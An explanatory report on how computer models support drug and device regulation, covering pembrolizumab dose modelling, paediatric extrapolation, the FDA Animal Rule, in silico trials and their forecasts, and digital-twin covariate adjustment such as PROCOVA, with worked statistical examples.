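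A patient's average drug level depends on the dose divided by the time between doses, so 400 milligrams every six weeks gives the same average as 200 every three. The model was needed to predict the highest and lowest levels. A larger dose produces a higher peak, which might cause more side effects, and a longer gap leads to a lower level just before the next infusion (the *trough*), when the drug might stop working.

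Merck used a *population pharmacokinetic model*, which is simpler than a PBPK model because it does not represent each organ. Statisticians fit it to blood samples from many patients. *Evaluation of dosing strategy for pembrolizumab for oncology indications* gives the equation for clearance in an earlier version:

CL = CL_typical × (weight / median weight)^α × e^η

CL_typical is the clearance of a typical patient, α describes how steeply clearance rises with body weight, and η varies randomly from patient to patient. The modeller can draw many values of η to simulate the range of drug levels a new schedule would produce.

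The model for the six-week schedule drew on 2,993 patients with melanoma or lung cancer from five trials. In *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma*, Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for Merck, explain why Merck expected the schedule to work. The simulated peak drug levels were lower than those in patients who had received the highest trial dose, 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks, and overall exposure was close to that of the approved schedules. Patients had done about equally well across at least a fivefold range of doses, so small differences in drug level were unlikely to matter.

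Regulators disagreed about whether this was enough. The European Commission approved the schedule in March 2019. FDA turned it down in February 2020, and Merck (2020) announced the decision without giving the reason. Merck reapplied that April, citing the need to keep cancer patients out of hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. FDA (2020) approved the schedule on 28 April for all the adult cancers that pembrolizumab then treated. By then the agency had interim results from a trial of the schedule in melanoma, in which tumours had shrunk in 39% of the first 44 patients. The new data and the pandemic may both have changed FDA's decision. An international guideline, ICH M15, now gives regulators a common framework for assessing such models.

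Cohen and colleagues report that drug levels across the trial's 101 patients fell within the range the model had predicted. Average troughs (the lowest levels between doses) were 17–22% lower than on 200 milligrams every three weeks, but 4–12% higher than on the originally approved dose of 2 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks. Tumours shrank in 50.5% of patients.

The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show that patients do equally well on both schedules. *Pembrolizumab Every 6 Weeks Versus Every 3 Weeks* compared hospital records of 80 lung cancer patients on each schedule and concluded that the two were comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. But its results are compatible with anything from a 15% lower to an 89% higher rate of progression or death on the six-week schedule. The best reason to believe the schedules are equivalent is still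 Merck's original one, that patients in randomised trials had done about equally well on very different doses.

### From adults to children

US law lets the FDA extend a finding of effectiveness from adults to children if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both. The developer usually still has to measure drug levels in some children and study safety in them. The developer uses a model to find the dose that gives children the exposure that worked in adults.

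A common starting point is the same kind of weight equation, with an exponent of 0.75. For a 20-kilogram child and a 70-kilogram adult, (20/70)^0.75 is 0.39, so the child's clearance and matching dose are both about 39% of the adult's. Scaling by weight alone would give 29%, which is too little. In newborns, the equation gives too high a dose because many of their enzymes have not matured. Doctors learned of this danger in the 1950s, when the antibiotic chloramphenicol killed newborns who could not clear it. PBPK models therefore include the growth of each organ and the maturation of each enzyme, but researchers need blood samples from infants to confirm the results.

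Epilepsy is probably the best example of successful extrapolation. In trials of earlier seizure drugs, FDA found that similar blood levels reduced partial-onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, by similar amounts in adults and children. It then began to approve drugs for these seizures in children without a separate trial of effectiveness. In November 2017 it approved lacosamide on this basis for children aged four and over, using adult trials, drug levels from both age groups and safety data from children. Farkas and colleagues (2019) later published a randomised trial in 343 children that confirmed the extrapolation, with lacosamide cutting seizure frequency by 32% compared with placebo.

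The same reasoning would have failed for depression. Most antidepressants that work in adults have not clearly beaten placebo in children, and trials in young people showed an increase in suicidal thoughts, which led FDA to add a warning in 2004. Even a model that perfectly matched children's drug levels to adults' would have missed both problems. Evidence from outside the model has to support the assumption that the disease responds the same way in children as in adults.

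If regulators are less sure that the disease is similar in children and adults, they can combine a small trial in children with the adult results. FDA's *Office of Translational Sciences 2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists work of this kind on belimumab, an antibody for the immune disease lupus. The trial enrolled only 93 children. About 53% of those given belimumab responded, compared with 44% of those given placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. FDA's statisticians used a Bayesian analysis, which starts from the adult results and updates them with the children's. The conclusion depends on a choice about how much weight to give the adult results, and with enough weight almost any small trial would look positive.

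Extrapolation is less suited to assessing safety, because a drug can affect growth or brain development in ways that no adult trial would reveal. Tests on young animals fill little of this gap. According to the same FDA report, they led directly to a warning about use in children for only 8.1% of products.

### The Animal Rule

The Animal Rule is the 2002 exception that lets FDA accept animal studies as evidence that a drug works against threats such as anthrax. It also covers radiological and nuclear threats. Developers cannot choose it to save time, since FDA allows it only when no other route to approval is possible, as *Vaccine Licensure in the Absence of Human Efficacy Data* explains. *Radiation and Chemical Program Research for Multi-Utility and Repurposed Countermeasures* lists four conditions for the evidence that the drug works:

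- Scientists understand reasonably well how the threat causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one animal species that should predict the human response. One species can be enough if researchers have shown that it is a good enough model.
- The animal studies measure something that matters to patients, usually survival.
- Researchers know enough about the drug's levels and effects in animals and people to choose a human dose.

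Modelling comes in at the last condition. Researchers infect or poison animals, treat them, and find the exposure that protects them. They then give the drug to healthy volunteers to measure how fast people clear it. For an injected drug, the human dose is

dose = protective exposure × human clearance

If monkeys survive at an exposure of 200 milligram-hours per litre and people clear the drug from 2 litres of blood per hour, people need a dose of 400 milligrams to reach the same exposure. Developers usually choose a higher dose to leave a margin. They also have to estimate how illness changes clearance, because the volunteers are healthy.

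For vaccines, antibody levels link the animal results to people. BioThrax, an anthrax vaccine, won approval in November 2015 for use after exposure to anthrax. According to *First vaccine approval under the FDA Animal Rule* (Beasley, Brasel and Comer, 2016), it was the first vaccine to gain a new use under that rule. Researchers vaccinated animals, exposed them to anthrax and fitted a curve relating each animal's antibody level to its chance of survival. They then checked how many vaccinated people reached a level that protected most of the animals.

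Few products have taken this route. In *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, Aebersold (2011) counts two approved drugs in the first nine years, despite heavy federal spending. Both were existing medicines with a new use, one against nerve agents and one against cyanide. In 2012, raxibacumab, an antibody against anthrax toxin, became the first entirely new drug approved by this route.

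Researchers normally can't check these approvals in people, because the emergencies are so rare. A partial exception is tecovirimat, which FDA approved for smallpox in 2018, largely because it saved monkeys from a lethal dose of the related mpox virus. At least 80% survived when treatment began four or five days after infection, while all the untreated animals in those studies died. When mpox later spread among people, US and Congolese researchers tested the drug in PALM007, a randomised trial of 597 patients. The results, announced in 2024, showed that patients' sores healed no faster than on placebo. This shows that a drug may not benefit people even when the human dose is correct. It does not prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox, because the patients generally started treatment later in their illness than the monkeys had, and too few of them died (1.7%) to test whether the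 drug prevents deaths.

Without animal tests, the rule would lose its evidence that the drug works. Researchers could still easily measure how fast people clear the drug, but they wouldn't know what exposure protects, so the dose calculation would have no target. For an antibody such as raxibacumab, tests on human cells could show how much neutralises the toxin, and a mechanistic model could estimate how much toxin an infected person carries. Records of past victims could help to check the course of the disease. However, the anthrax attacks of 2001 caused only 11 cases of the inhaled form in the United States, and none of those patients took raxibacumab. Cell tests would cover even less of what kills people in radiation sickness, which damages the bone marrow, gut and other organs over weeks.

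Outbreaks sometimes let researchers run a human trial instead, as they did for mpox, but nobody can plan a trial around a nerve agent attack. The government could stockpile unapproved treatments, and Aebersold notes that it has already stockpiled several. Doctors would then be treating victims based on a model whose central prediction, that the drug saves lives, nobody had tested in animals or people.

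## What have trials in simulated patients shown?

Trials in simulated patients have reproduced the results of several real medical device trials, and FDA accepts one diabetes simulator in place of animal tests. There is much less evidence for drugs. Modellers have forecast a few drug trials before the results came out, but in most of them success was already public or widely expected. The forecast for a large heart trial that produced a surprising result in 2026 was wrong.

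### Building a simulated trial

An in silico trial starts with a model of the disease. For type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, a heavily simplified version is

dG/dt = R − (k + S × I) × G

Here G is the blood glucose level, R is the rate at which glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver, and I is the insulin level. The tissues take up some glucose without insulin, at a rate set by k, and S describes how strongly they respond to insulin. Each set of values for R, k and S defines one virtual patient.

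The modeller then usually works through these steps:

1. Decide which parameters are the same for everyone and which vary between patients.
2. Draw values for the varying parameters from the ranges that researchers have measured in real people.
3. Discard combinations that could not belong to a living patient.
4. Weight the remaining virtual patients so that, as a group, they resemble the people in a real trial.
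5. Simulate the treatment by changing the part of the model it acts on, such as I for an insulin injection.
6. Calculate the endpoint, the outcome the trial is meant to compare, with and without the treatment.
7. Check the result against data that played no part in building the model.

Each virtual patient can take both the drug and the placebo, so the two groups cannot differ by chance as they can in real trials. But the modeller has a lot of freedom in the third and fourth steps. *Improving neuroendocrine tumor treatments with mathematical modeling* describes accepting only parameter sets that meet criteria fixed in advance. Otherwise, a modeller could keep adjusting the criteria until the drug looked good.

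Weighting can change a simulated trial's result considerably. Suppose half the virtual patients have mild disease and half severe, and the drug helps 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones. The simulated trial would show a benefit in 25% of patients. If 80% of the people in the real trial have mild disease, the modeller gives each mild case a weight of 1.6 and each severe case a weight of 0.4, and the figure falls to 16%.

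*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team simulated a hepatitis B trial. The team fitted an infection model to data from 386 patients and used it to generate 100,000 virtual ones. They rejected about 12% as biologically impossible, adjusted the rest to match the levels of a viral protein in real patients, and ran the trial on 32,000 of them. As in the real study, virtual patients who started with less of the protein responded better, but the share who cleared it differed from the real result.

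### A diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

An artificial pancreas is an insulin pump controlled by software that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes. In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal tests of this software. The simulator contains 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It also simulates sensor and pump errors. According to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, it simulates a day of treatment in under two seconds, so developers can quickly test situations that would be dangerous for a real patient.

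The simulator replaced only the animal stage. *Diabetes Technology* warns that software may perform well in simulation but badly in people, and developers still go on to human trials. Balmus and colleagues report that six control programs have since reached clinical practice, and that regulators in both the United States and Europe have cleared two of them. The FDA now also accepts simulator tests of some modified insulins and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*.

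In the version the FDA accepted in 2008, a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and dinner had exactly the same rise in glucose, although many people with diabetes respond less strongly to insulin at some times of day than at others. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that modellers fixed this only in the 2017 version. The flaw was tolerable because an artificial pancreas keeps measuring glucose and can correct a poor dose, and because human trials came next. A model that has to predict a drug's benefit over five years is not corrected in this way.

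Researchers have run a harder test on virtual intensive care patients. In intensive care, glucose can rise dangerously even in people without diabetes. *Validation of a virtual patient and virtual trials method* used records of 211 patients from a trial that compared a strict glucose target with a looser one. For each patient, the researchers calculated how S, the response to insulin, had changed from hour to hour. They then simulated giving each patient the other group's treatment. The simulated results were within 1–10% of the real results of patients on that treatment. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effect of a new dosing plan, though both groups received insulin, whose action was already well understood.

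### Breast scans and brain stents

The other two landmark trials were demonstrations, and neither replaced a test that a regulator had required. In VICTRE, eight FDA scientists compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. They generated 2,986 virtual patients, put artificial masses or specks of calcium into some of them, and simulated the X-rays (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*). A program then read the images and found lesions more reliably with tomosynthesis for every breast size and lesion type, in agreement with an earlier human trial.

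That human trial scanned more than 400 women with both methods and had radiologists interpret the images. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that the program had an easier task, because it was given the shape of each lesion and where to look, and only had to detect whether a lesion was there. VICTRE can therefore show which machine gives a clearer picture of a tumour, but not how often a tired radiologist would miss it or whether earlier detection would save lives. FDA approved tomosynthesis in 2011, but researchers are still comparing the two methods in a trial of more than 100,000 patients, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*.

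Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues (2021), in *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights*, simulated a treatment for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Doctors place a flow diverter, a fine mesh tube, across the opening of the bulge so that less blood enters and the blood inside can clot and seal it. The researchers simulated 82 artery shapes, each with normal and with high blood pressure, which gave 164 virtual patients. The device succeeded in 82.9% of the virtual patients with normal blood pressure, compared with 74.8%, 76.8% and 86.8% of patients in three real trials.

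The agreement between those percentages is less direct than it appears, because the real and simulated trials defined success differently. In the real trials, success meant that a scan showed the aneurysm had closed. The simulation calculated how much the device slowed the blood, and the researchers counted a large enough reduction as a success. In the simulation, the device failed more often in patients who had high blood pressure or another artery branching off near the aneurysm. Real trials rarely include enough of these patients to measure such differences, so the simulation gives doctors specific risk factors to look for.

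### Why a new drug is harder to simulate

The breast and stent trials relied on well-established physics. The share of X-rays that passes straight through a layer of tissue is e^(−μx), where x is the thickness of the layer and μ is a constant measured for each kind of tissue. Blood follows the equations of fluid motion, and the manufacturer knows the dimensions of the stent's mesh to a fraction of a millimetre. These equations hold in every patient. The anatomy differs, but doctors can see it on a scan.

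The diabetes simulator depends on biology, but by 2008 doctors had been treating people with insulin for more than 80 years. A modeller working on a new drug may not know all the molecules involved in the disease, how fast each one acts, or how the body will compensate when the drug blocks one of them. Many of the rates used in the model come from cells in a dish or from mice. A model that leaves out an important process will still produce a plausible-looking forecast. Even the stent simulation could not calculate whether blood would clot inside the aneurysm, because clotting depends on more than flow. Balmus and colleagues consider device simulations more advanced than drug simulations, because it is clearer how a device acts on an organ.

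### Fitting a trial that has already finished

Modellers often support a drug model by showing that it reproduces a past trial. This is weak evidence, because a wrong model can fit the same data as a correct one. Suppose one virtual patient in the diabetes equation has k = 1 and S = 3, and another has k = 3 and S = 1. At an insulin level of 1, both clear glucose at the same rate and settle at the same glucose level. If the insulin level doubles, glucose falls to 57% of its former level in the first patient and to 80% in the second. A modeller with trial data from only the lower insulin level could not tell which patient was realistic.

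Simulated results sometimes match human results partly because the simulation was built on similar data. Balmus and colleagues describe a simulation of two fast-acting insulins that matched laboratory experiments on people, but its inputs came from experiments of the same kind.

Testing a model on a trial that was not used to adjust it is a better check. A 2025 model of pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare disease of the lung's blood vessels, used 4,909 virtual patients. The modellers adjusted it to match five trials, then tested it on a sixth, of the drug treprostinil. However, the sixth trial's results were already public, so the modellers could have known what the model needed to predict. They also identified a group of virtual patients who benefited more than the rest and could be recognised from two substances the body produces. A company could use these substances to choose patients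 for a future trial.

### Forecasts made before the results

A forecast is more convincing if modellers commit to it before they can see the result. The table compares four such forecasts with what the trials found.

| Real trial | Forecast | Result | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA2, lung cancer | 40% lower rate of progression | 38% lower rate of progression or death | The treatment had worked |
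| MARIPOSA, lung cancer | 40% lower rate of progression | 30% lower rate of progression or death | The treatment had worked |
| ORION-4, heart disease | 25% lower risk of major events | Lower risk, by an amount not yet published | Similar drugs had worked |
| Lp(a)HORIZON, heart disease | Fewer major events | No reduction | No large trial had tested this approach |

The FLAURA2 trial tested whether adding chemotherapy to osimertinib, a pill for some lung cancers, delays progression of the disease. Novadiscovery, a French simulation company, forecast the result with the oncologist Michaël Duruisseaux, who posted the forecast on X on 8 September 2023, three days before the trial's results were presented. *Prospective validation of an EGFR-Mutated NSCLC mechanistic computational disease model*, by Duruisseaux, Masson and colleagues, reports a predicted median of 25.9 months before progression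 on the combination. The trial's own doctors measured 25.5 months.

The forecast was less accurate when compared with a second reading of the scans, by reviewers who did not know which treatment each patient had received. They put the median at 29.4 months on the combination and 19.9 on osimertinib alone, figures that Novadiscovery (2023) included in its press release. The forecast was 3.5 months too short for the combination and 2.6 too short for osimertinib, though the difference between the two treatments was still about right.

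The forecast also did not test whether the combination works, because the trial's sponsor, AstraZeneca, had already announced in May that it does. AJMC's *Osimertinib plus chemotherapy improves PFS vs osimertinib alone in EGFR positive NSCLC* (2023) reported a "strong improvement". In a trial of 557 patients, a statistically significant result implied that the rate of progression or death fell by at least about 20%. Two earlier trials had added chemotherapy to an older drug of the same kind and reduced that rate by about half. A guess halfway between 20% and 50% would have been 35%, almost as close to the actual 38% as the model's forecast was.

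Most of the paper's authors worked for the company, so they were judging their own model. They ran repeated statistical tests comparing the simulated and real curves, found no significant difference in 94–98% of the tests, and took this as confirmation. But a test can also fail to find a difference because the data are too noisy.

**MARIPOSA** compared a different drug combination with osimertinib. Novadiscovery announced in *New demonstration of the predictive potential of an in silico clinical trial* (2023) that it had "successfully predicted" the result, because the forecast's margin of error overlapped with the trial's. But the model had predicted a benefit a third larger than the real one. The company had shared the forecast only with Janssen, which sponsored the trial and was its partner in developing the model. It published the forecast only after the result was out, so outsiders might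 never have heard of it if it had been badly wrong.

For patients on osimertinib alone, the model predicted a median of 18.1 months, and the median in the trial was 16.6. The FLAURA2 result for the same drug, from a month earlier, was 16.7 months, which would have been a more accurate prediction than the model's. Some of the gap may arise because the model leaves out deaths without progression, which were counted in the trial.

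The third forecast concerned **inclisiran**, a twice-yearly injection to lower LDL cholesterol. Novartis, which sells the drug, sponsored SIRIUS, a simulated trial with 204,691 virtual patients. BiotechHunter's *In Silico Study Assessing the Impact of Inclisiran* dates the trial to November and December 2023. The simulation predicted that, compared with placebo, inclisiran would lower LDL cholesterol by 49.7% and the five-year risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke by 25.2%.

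In November 2026 Novartis announced that inclisiran reduced major cardiovascular events in ORION-4, a real trial of 16,124 people. HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026) reports that the company will not publish the size of the reduction until the first half of 2027. Even then, the comparison with simulated results will be rough, because ORION-4 also counts urgent procedures to reopen heart arteries.

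A simple calculation gives nearly the same forecast as SIRIUS. Pooled trials of statins suggest that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 millimole per litre reduces the risk of major vascular events by about 22%. At that rate, a patient whose LDL cholesterol fell by half from 2.5 millimoles per litre would have about a 27% lower risk (1 − 0.78^1.25). If ORION-4 finds a reduction of around a quarter, the result will support the established link between cholesterol and heart disease at least as much as it supports the model. The simulation could still be used to predict what this calculation cannot, such as which patients benefit most.

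The last forecast was for **pelacarsen**, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle. People with high levels have more heart attacks, but nobody had shown that lowering those levels with a drug prevents heart attacks. Peyronnet and colleagues adjusted a heart-disease model to match a trial of another drug, and checked the link between lipoprotein(a) and heart attacks against a further trial and a Danish population study. Before the pelacarsen result was out, they forecast "a consistent clinical benefit". Peyronnet also worked on Wang, Courcelles and colleagues' *Credibility assessment of a mechanistic model of atherosclerosis to predict cardiovascular outcomes*, which evaluates the model behind SIRIUS.

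The real trial enrolled more than 8,300 adults in 42 countries. Pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026), but patients who took it had as many major cardiovascular events as those on placebo (Soundappan, *Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a) but does not reduce major cardiovascular events*, 2026).

Nobody yet knows why. *Five Trials, Five Different Questions* lists several possibilities. The treatment may have come too late, after decades of damage, or the patients' other medicines may already have removed most of the removable risk. Lowering the whole lipoprotein(a) particle may also miss the part of it that does the harm. Trials of other drugs that lower lipoprotein(a) should help decide between these explanations.

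Many cardiologists had expected pelacarsen to work, and the modellers built that expectation into the equations, so the simulation could not independently test it. If a regulator had accepted the forecast in place of the trial, patients might have taken an ineffective injection for years.

### More virtual patients do not correct a wrong model

SIRIUS had almost 13 times as many participants as ORION-4, but that does not make it better evidence. A larger simulation reduces only sampling error, the error that comes from which patients happen to be in the sample. It does nothing about model error. If the true event rate is p, the model's rate is wrong by b, and the trial has n virtual patients, the typical total error is roughly

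√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

The next table assumes an event rate of 20% and a model that is wrong by 5 percentage points.

| Virtual patients | Sampling error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

With 100,000 virtual patients, the modeller could report a 95% margin of error of about a quarter of a point, but the actual error would be 20 times larger. This *false precision* is easy to overlook because in a real trial a narrow margin of error usually means a more reliable answer.

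The size of a simulated trial can also hide how few people it is based on. To simulate FLAURA2, Novadiscovery created 5,000 virtual patients using demographic data from 30 real ones, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Novadiscovery trial simulation predicts close phase 3 results for AstraZeneca* (2023). If half of a group of 30 have some characteristic, the true share among all such patients could plausibly be from about a third to two-thirds. Generating 5,000 virtual patients from those 30 does not reduce that uncertainty.

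A stroke study shows how a simulation can turn an uncertain result into a statistically significant one. *Treatment Efficacy Analysis in Acute Ischemic Stroke Patients Using In Silico Modeling* describes a program trained on a small set of patients to predict how much brain tissue each would lose under different treatments. The predicted losses differed significantly between treatments. The patients' measured losses followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant. The researchers suggest that the method could make trials smaller. Comparing treatments within the same patient removes some noise, but the test treated the predictions as measurements and did not account for the chance that the program had learned the wrong pattern from so few people.

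Modellers can get a more realistic margin of error by rerunning the simulated trial with different assumptions and reporting how much the result changes. Peyronnet's team varied its assumptions for pelacarsen and still forecast a benefit. This method covers only the uncertainties that modellers think to include.

### What the absence of a side effect means

Real trials have plenty of sampling error, especially for rare harms. Suppose a trial has n patients and none of them suffers a particular side effect. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

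p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, according to what statisticians call the *rule of three*. At that rate, the drug could harm 1,000 of every million people who take it. The rule assumes that trial participants resemble the people who will later take the drug and that doctors would recognise the side effect if they saw it.

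If 100,000 virtual patients had no cases of a harm, the same rule would give a maximum rate of about 1 in 33,000. That figure would be meaningless unless the model included whatever causes the harm. Simulated trials also usually leave out missed doses, dosing errors and other medicines, as Balmus and colleagues point out, and these cause some of the harm that drugs do in practice.

Monkeys tolerated the antibody TGN1412, but it caused cytokine storms in people. If modellers had based virtual volunteers on the monkeys' cells, they could have missed this reaction no matter how many volunteers they simulated.

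## Can digital twins shrink or replace control groups?

Digital twins, which forecast how trial participants would fare without the new treatment, can moderately shrink control groups in some trials, but they cannot safely replace control groups in most diseases. If the trial still assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo, a poor forecast makes the result less precise than the developer hoped, but if forecasts replace the placebo group, any error in them becomes an error in the estimate of how well the drug works. People often use names such as "digital twin trial" or "synthetic control" for both designs.

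### Adding forecasts to a randomised trial

The best-documented way to add forecasts to a randomised trial is PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment. Its developer, the San Francisco company Unlearn.AI, submitted it to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) describes three steps:

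1. Train a model on past patients who received a placebo or standard care, so that it predicts a patient's outcome from measurements taken before treatment.
2. Estimate how closely the forecasts follow real outcomes, and use this to calculate how many patients the new trial needs.
3. Run the trial with random assignment, then adjust the result for each participant's forecast.

The forecast serves as a *covariate*, a fact about the patient that helps to explain the outcome. Statisticians have long adjusted trials for covariates such as age and severity of disease. PROCOVA combines many of them into one number, which can capture patterns that a simple adjustment misses. The adjusted estimate is

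effect = (Y_drug − Y_placebo) − β × (F_drug − F_placebo)

Here Y is a group's average outcome, F is its average forecast, and β measures how strongly outcomes rise with forecasts in the trial itself.

Suppose patients in an Alzheimer's trial decline by 6 points on placebo and 4 on the drug, an apparent benefit of 2 points. The forecasts averaged 6 points of decline in the placebo group and 5.5 in the drug group, so by chance the drug group had slightly milder disease. If β is 1, the adjustment subtracts the full 0.5-point difference between the forecasts, leaving a benefit of 1.5 points.

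If the model is out of date and predicts 3 points too much decline for everyone, the forecasts average 9 and 8.5, but the gap between them is still half a point and the adjusted benefit is still 1.5. If the forecasts are pure noise, β comes out close to zero and the adjustment does almost nothing. Because the forecasts use only information from before treatment, random assignment makes their errors the same on average in both groups, so the errors cancel. EMA agreed that the estimate stays sound however bad the model is, provided the trial is reasonably large and the developer finalizes the model without using the trial's data.

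The quality of the forecast determines how much precision the trial gains. If r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and σ² is the variance of outcomes between patients, then

variance of the estimate = (1 − r²) × σ² × (1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo)

With 500 patients in each group and no forecasts, the variance is 0.004 × σ². If r is 0.5, the first factor is 0.75, and a trial with 500 patients on the drug and 300 on placebo has the same variance, since 0.75 × (1/500 + 1/300) is also 0.004. The developer can therefore enrol 200 fewer people on placebo without losing precision.

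| Correlation (r) | Fall in variance | Placebo patients needed with 500 on the drug | Patients needed per group if both shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 417 | 455 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 | 375 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 171 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 52 | 95 |

Because the gain depends on the square of r, a mediocre forecast reduces the number of patients needed by very little. Shrinking both groups removes more patients than shrinking only the placebo group, 250 instead of 200 when r is 0.5. But shrinking only the placebo group keeps 500 people on the drug, which helps doctors find side effects, and gives each volunteer a better chance of receiving the new treatment.

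### What EMA accepted

EMA qualified PROCOVA in September 2022, so any developer may rely on it in Phase 2 and 3 trials whose main outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a memory score. The qualification does not cover trials whose main outcome is deaths or heart attacks. EMA did not endorse any particular forecasting model, and it warned that a good one may be impossible to build for some diseases. A model trained on old records may also predict poorly once doctors treat the disease differently.

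A developer who overestimates r will run a trial that is too small. Suppose the developer assumes that r is 0.5 and plans the trial of 500 and 300 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. If r is actually 0.3, the chance falls to about 84%, and if the forecasts are useless, to about 80%. This makes the trial more likely to miss a good drug but doesn't raise its chance of passing a useless one. EMA wants developers to estimate r in patients the model was not trained on, and to plan the trial using a value lower than that estimate.

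EMA agreed that PROCOVA controls the rate of false positives if outcomes vary equally in both groups or if the groups are the same size. A trial with a smaller placebo group therefore relies on outcomes varying equally. If the drug helps some patients a lot and others not at all, outcomes will vary more in the drug group, and the statisticians need a method that allows for this.

Developers also have to show that the forecast improves on ordinary adjustment. If age and baseline severity already give a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, adjusting for them reduces the variance by 16% without a digital twin. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the remaining variance by only another 11%, although its maker could accurately advertise a 25% reduction compared with no adjustment.

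European regulators' statisticians have since become more doubtful about smaller trials. At a May 2026 meeting, minuted by the European statisticians' federation EFSPI (2026), they questioned whether developers should use covariates to justify smaller samples at all, because a trial also has to assess safety, secondary outcomes and subgroups. They also objected that nobody can interpret a score that combines many measurements. The industry's statisticians asked why a score needs to be interpretable if it is used only to improve precision.

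The industry has the better argument about interpretability, since random assignment protects the estimate from bias whatever goes into the score. The regulators' point about safety is harder to answer, because a good forecast of memory loss does not help anyone judge whether the drug injures the liver, and having fewer placebo patients makes it harder to tell a side effect from ordinary illness.

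### The gains so far

The paper that introduced the method, *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020), estimated that realistic forecasts could reduce sample sizes by 10% to 30%. Researchers from AbbVie and Unlearn later tried the method on AWARE, AbbVie's trial of the antibody tilavonemab in 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. *Using AI-generated digital twins to boost clinical trial efficiency in Alzheimer's disease* (2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.39 between the forecasts and patients' decline over 96 weeks. The researchers calculated that the trial could have enrolled 9% to 15% fewer people overall, or 17% to 26% fewer in the control group. The formula above gives the same figures.

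That is the lower half of the promised range, and the saving is hypothetical, because researchers added the twins only after AWARE had finished and the drug had failed. EMA's evidence also came from simulations and a reanalysis of a completed trial, in Alzheimer's. A better test would be a trial that enrolled fewer controls because of its forecasts and then reported whether those forecasts correlated with outcomes as strongly as planned.

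Few developers seem to be asking regulators to accept such trials. The European statisticians told EFSPI that they see few submissions with combined scores and few that use machine learning for this purpose. FDA's drug centre has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) lists digital twins among the uses, but the total does not show how many submissions included them. FDA does not object to the underlying statistics. Its 2023 guidance recommends adjusting for covariates that strongly predict the outcome, according to *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials*.

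### Replacing the control group

An *external control arm* is a comparison group from outside the trial, such as patients from earlier trials or from hospital records. A developer can compare the treated patients with these people directly or use their records to forecast how the treated patients would have fared. With forecasts, the estimate becomes

effect = Y_drug − F_drug

If digital twins replace the whole control group, there are no placebo patients whose forecasts contain the same error, so the error does not cancel out. In the Alzheimer's example, a model that predicts 3 points too much decline would make a useless drug appear to prevent 3 points of decline. As in simulated trials, adding more patients would not correct the error.

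Errors often arise because people who join trials differ from other patients in ways that nobody recorded. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that 60% of frail patients and 20% of sturdier ones die within a year. If half the patients in the hospital records are frail, 40% of all the patients in those records die. If only a fifth of the trial's participants are frail, 28% of the participants die, so the drug seems to save 12 lives per 100 patients. A statistician can correct for frailty if the records include it, but many hospital records don't.

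Medical care also changes over time. In trials for advanced melanoma, typical survival rose from under a year to several years as new drugs arrived in the 2010s, so almost any treatment would look effective if its patients were compared with patients from 2008. Differences in measurement can instead make a drug look worse. Trials often scan patients every six to eight weeks, so they detect tumour growth earlier than a clinic that scans every few months.

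Despite these problems, external controls can be convincing when the disease is predictable and the effect is large. CLN2 disease, a rare inherited brain disorder, usually takes away a child's ability to walk within a few years. In 2017, FDA approved cerliponase alfa, an enzyme infused into the fluid around the brain, after comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from a disease registry. Over 96 weeks, FDA counted a lasting, serious loss of motor function in one treated child and 21 untreated children. Children with CLN2 disease do not recover on their own, and it is hard to think of a hidden difference between the groups that would explain such a large gap.

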